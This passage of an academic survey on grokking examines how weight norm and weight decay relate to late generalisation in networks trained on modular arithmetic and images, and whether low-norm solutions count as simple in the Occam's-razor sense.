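$$\sum_i |\theta_i|\,\left\|\frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta_i}\right\|,$$

which charges each weight for its size multiplied by its influence on the output. If this sum is small, we can delete most of the connections at random, enlarge the rest to compensate, and change the output very little. What is left is a small circuit. Unlike the squared norm, the sum stays the same when we rescale a ReLU unit, because the influence of each weight shrinks as the weight grows.

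Jacot's measure matches circuit size less closely than Musat's matches program length. Translating a circuit into a network and back can square the number of gates, so a search for the least complex network might return a circuit with a million gates when a thousand would be enough. Jacot's measure also penalises abrupt changes. A step function needs very few gates, but no network with a finite value of the measure can approximate it closely everywhere.

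Musat's theorem applies to the norm that people penalise in practice, but it requires a looped architecture and fixed precision. Jacot's theorem covers a common architecture, but not the penalty people use.

### Grokking on arithmetic

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers to fill in tables of operations such as division modulo 97. They encoded each number as an unrelated symbol, so the network had to learn the arithmetic from the examples. They trained it on half of the division table's 9,312 entries, and it had about 400,000 weights, not counting those that represent the symbols.

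Training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half of the table stayed near chance, about 1%, until roughly step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to approach 100%. The same architecture, trained on the same data, therefore went from a fit that did not generalise to one that generalised almost perfectly, a larger contrast than any image experiment offers.

Power and colleagues also studied the table for combining the 120 permutations of five objects. With 25 to 30% of the table in the training set, removing a further 1% raised the median time to reach 99% accuracy by 40 to 50%. Weight decay helped more than any other change they tried, and more than halved the data the network needed compared with most of the alternatives. Decay towards the starting weights also helped, but less than decay towards zero, so they concluded that a preference for weights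 near zero explains only part of the benefit.

### The explanation from the norm

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) explain grokking by how training and test loss depend on the norm of the weights. They trained networks with the norm held fixed at many different values and plotted both losses against it. The training loss is L-shaped, high at small norms and near zero above a critical norm $w_c$. The test loss is U-shaped, with its minimum near $w_c$. Networks below $w_c$ cannot fit the training data, so among those that do fit, the ones with the smallest norm have the lowest test loss.

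A network that starts with a norm above $w_c$ first moves to a nearby fit that predicts badly. The loss then has almost no slope, and weight decay is the main force left. It shrinks the weights by a fraction $\eta\gamma$ at each step, where $\gamma$ is the strength of the decay, so the norm reaches $w_c$ after about

$$\frac{\ln(w_0/w_c)}{\eta\gamma}$$

steps from a starting norm $w_0$. If the norm starts at twice $w_c$ and the learning rate is 0.001, this takes about 700 steps with a decay of 1 and 7,000 with a decay of 0.1.

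In a one-layer transformer learning addition modulo 113, Liu and colleagues found that the time to generalise was inversely proportional to the strength of weight decay over roughly two orders of magnitude. The weight norm rose while the network memorised, then fell below its starting value as test accuracy improved. Training and test accuracy rose almost together when they fixed the norm at 0.8 of its usual starting value throughout training.

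In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026), networks trained with a weight decay of 3 grokked at norms of 48.9, 48.7 and 49.1 as the learning rate varied tenfold, although the time to grok varied sevenfold. The critical norm grew with the size of the table, from 42 for arithmetic modulo 29 to 67 for modulo 97. It also fell with stronger decay, from about 63 at a strength of 0.3 to 55 at 1 and 49 at 3. The task alone therefore does not fix the norm at which networks grok, and that norm may partly reflect the balance between the loss and the decay. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports a looser regularity, with the typical weight size at the moment of grokking varying by 14.5% across five networks of the same width but different activation functions and settings.

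*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) describes the slow phase as gradient descent on the norm, restricted to weights with zero training loss. Its simplest case is a linear model with three weights and one training example, with inputs $(1, 1, 1)$ and target 3. Any three weights that add up to 3 fit this example. A model that memorises it with weights $(3, 1, -1)$ then drifts to the minimum-norm solution $(1, 1, 1)$, which adds any three numbers correctly. If the true rule were three times the first number, the same drift would move the model away from it.

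### Which norm, and for which rules

Two theoretical papers from 2026 examine when late improvement should happen. *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* analyses how much the test error in linear regression changes during the last small reduction in training error before an exact fit. When the true rule uses few features, the test error falls, and it falls more steeply for sparser rules and for norms closer to $\ell_1$. With the Euclidean norm, however, the last reduction raises the test error if the labels are noisy and leaves it unchanged at leading order if they are not. When the true rule is not sparse, the last reduction raises the test error for every norm from $\ell_1$ to the Euclidean norm.

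There are two ways to reconcile these results with grokking under ordinary weight decay, which penalises the Euclidean norm. A linear model can improve late because decay slowly removes what is left of its starting weights, as in the two-weight example that started from $(6,-3)$. In networks, a small Euclidean norm of the weights can amount to a small $\ell_1$ norm of the function they compute, as in diagonal linear networks. In the same paper's experiments, diagonal networks with smaller starting weights, which are closer to the $\ell_1$ case, improved more in the last stage. A transformer trained on modular arithmetic improved less in that stage when its outputs were scaled up, which roughly fits the theory.

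In *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent*, Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin (2026) study networks with skip connections trained on squared error with weight decay. They split the test error into three parts: error from the data, including label noise and gaps between the training inputs; the remaining training error; and prediction variation, which measures how much the network's output changes within the region around each training input.

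In this account, grokking occurs when the training error becomes small before the prediction variation has had time to shrink. Wang and colleagues prove that the variation then falls if training stays near a perfect fit for long enough and the network is approximately homogeneous, meaning that scaling its weights scales its output in a nearly fixed way. The proof requires smooth units, which excludes ReLU, and assumes that the loss has zero gradient when all weights are zero. It does not show that training ends at the minimum-norm solution. The prediction variation must fall for predictions to improve, and the norm matters only through its effect on that variation.

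### Grokking while the norm rises

Power and colleagues' most famous run, on division, took nearly a million steps and used Adam without weight decay. They left decay out to show how late generalisation can begin. An explanation in which weight decay drives the norm down therefore cannot account for the best-known example of grokking.

Later experiments found that the weight norm can increase in such runs. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023), a network with one hidden layer grokked modular arithmetic without weight decay while its norm increased, and the same happened on a polynomial regression task. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports that the norm also rose steadily when networks trained with Adam grokked modular addition and subtraction.

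The networks in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), however, did not grok modular addition without weight decay or some other regulariser. The optimiser may account for some of the disagreement. *The Slingshot Mechanism* (2022) links grokking to slingshot effects, in which training under an adaptive optimiser such as Adam swings repeatedly between stable and unstable phases. Under strong weight decay, both disappear and the network reaches high accuracy quickly, although training does not become more stable.

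The explanation of grokking in the 2023 paper on lazy and rich training does not depend on the weight norm. At first the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features, as very wide networks do, and it fits the training data even though those features do not suit the task. Later it changes its features, and test accuracy rises. The length of the first stage depends on settings such as the scale of the network's output.

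These cases refute the idea that grokking needs a falling norm, but they are weaker evidence against the claim that low-norm solutions generalise better. With a cross-entropy loss, the weights of a good classifier grow without limit, so the norm can rise while the margin improves. This explanation does not apply to the regression task, where the outputs have to match given numbers. But under squared error, gradient descent without a penalty stops once it fits the training data exactly, so test performance can improve late in training only if the training error has not quite reached zero. The comparison is therefore not between two exact fits.

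### From arithmetic to images

Liu and colleagues also produced grokking on MNIST, but only after cutting the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and multiplying the starting weights by a constant, which was 9 in their tests of how weight decay affects timing. With ordinary starting weights there was no long delay. For decay strengths between 0.1 and 1, the time to generalise was again inversely proportional to the decay. With weaker decay the network generalised sooner than this formula predicts, which they attribute to implicit regularisation. In a test on molecules, a network with starting weights three times the usual size showed a sharp late drop in test loss without any weight decay.

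They attribute the difference between arithmetic and images to representation, meaning how the network encodes its inputs. In modular arithmetic, a bad encoding gives chance accuracy and a good one gives 100%. The raw pixels of MNIST digits are already a fairly good encoding, so memorising them hurts test accuracy much less, and reducing the norm later improves it less on the full data set. Even Minnorm training lowered the MNIST test error only slightly.

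The MNIST experiment started from enlarged weights, which raises a further doubt. Weight decay may have helped by removing a harmful leftover of the starting weights, as it does in linear regression. The result would then be evidence that weight decay can correct a bad initialisation, but not that a norm below the usual one helps.

The curves of loss against norm don't settle the question either. At each norm, Liu and colleagues recorded the test loss only of the fit that training found, and other fits with the same norm might predict better or worse. Training at a large norm also keeps a network closer to a linear model with fixed features, which could raise the test error by itself.

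The size of the dataset matters in both domains. Power and colleagues found that training and test accuracy rose closer together when the network saw more of the table. Liu and colleagues found that training and test losses depended on the norm in similar ways when the network was trained on the full set of IMDb film reviews. Grokking is therefore most informative about cases with just enough data to determine the rule. An image network trained on 50,000 varied photographs may be far from that point, and nobody has shown that photographs have an exact short rule that a network could learn.

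### Whether low norm is simplicity, and whether simplicity justifies it

Many researchers explain why models that fit their training data exactly predict well by calling low-norm solutions simple and invoking Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the classical generalisation guarantees support a different principle, because they depend on the low capacity of a class of models, not on the simplicity of its members. A small class made up entirely of complicated models has the same guarantee as an equally small class of simple ones, while the family of curves $\sin(\alpha x)$, with a single adjustable parameter, has infinite capacity.

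How simple an individual model is depends on the language used to describe it. In the linear results, for example, changing the units of one feature changed which exact fit had the smallest norm. Anyone who prefers low norms therefore has to explain why low norms are good in one particular parameterisation, which is a more specific assumption than a general preference for simplicity.

Musat's theorem answers part of this objection. For looped networks with fixed precision, low norm corresponds to a standard notion of simplicity, and the choice of programming language no longer matters for very complex functions. The choice can still matter a great deal on a finite data set, since a suitable language can give almost any particular function a short program.

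The theorem also gives a bound on test error that holds whatever process generated the data. The proof works by counting the networks that have short descriptions, so the guarantee comes from the small size of that class, as in the classical theory, and not from the small norm itself. The same argument would apply to any other list of networks, however complicated, if we assigned the short descriptions to them instead. Whether a network with a small norm can fit the data at all is a separate question that depends on the data.

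Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three ways to justify a preference for simplicity. One is to assume that the world is simple. They find this too sweeping, and point out that using the success of machine learning as evidence for it would be backwards, since the assumption is meant to explain that success. Another is that people collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns in them. Modular arithmetic is an extreme case, because the experimenters generated every example from a one-line formula.

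The last option is to defend the preference for small weights separately for each domain. For photographs, Batterman and Woodward argue that images have specific statistical regularities that deep networks are well suited to exploit. Teney and colleagues found that the bias of ReLU networks towards simple functions is nearly optimal for classifying images but a poor match for tabular data. If each domain needs its own defence, success on modular arithmetic cannot justify a preference for small weights on photographs, and the size of the benefit there has to be measured directly.
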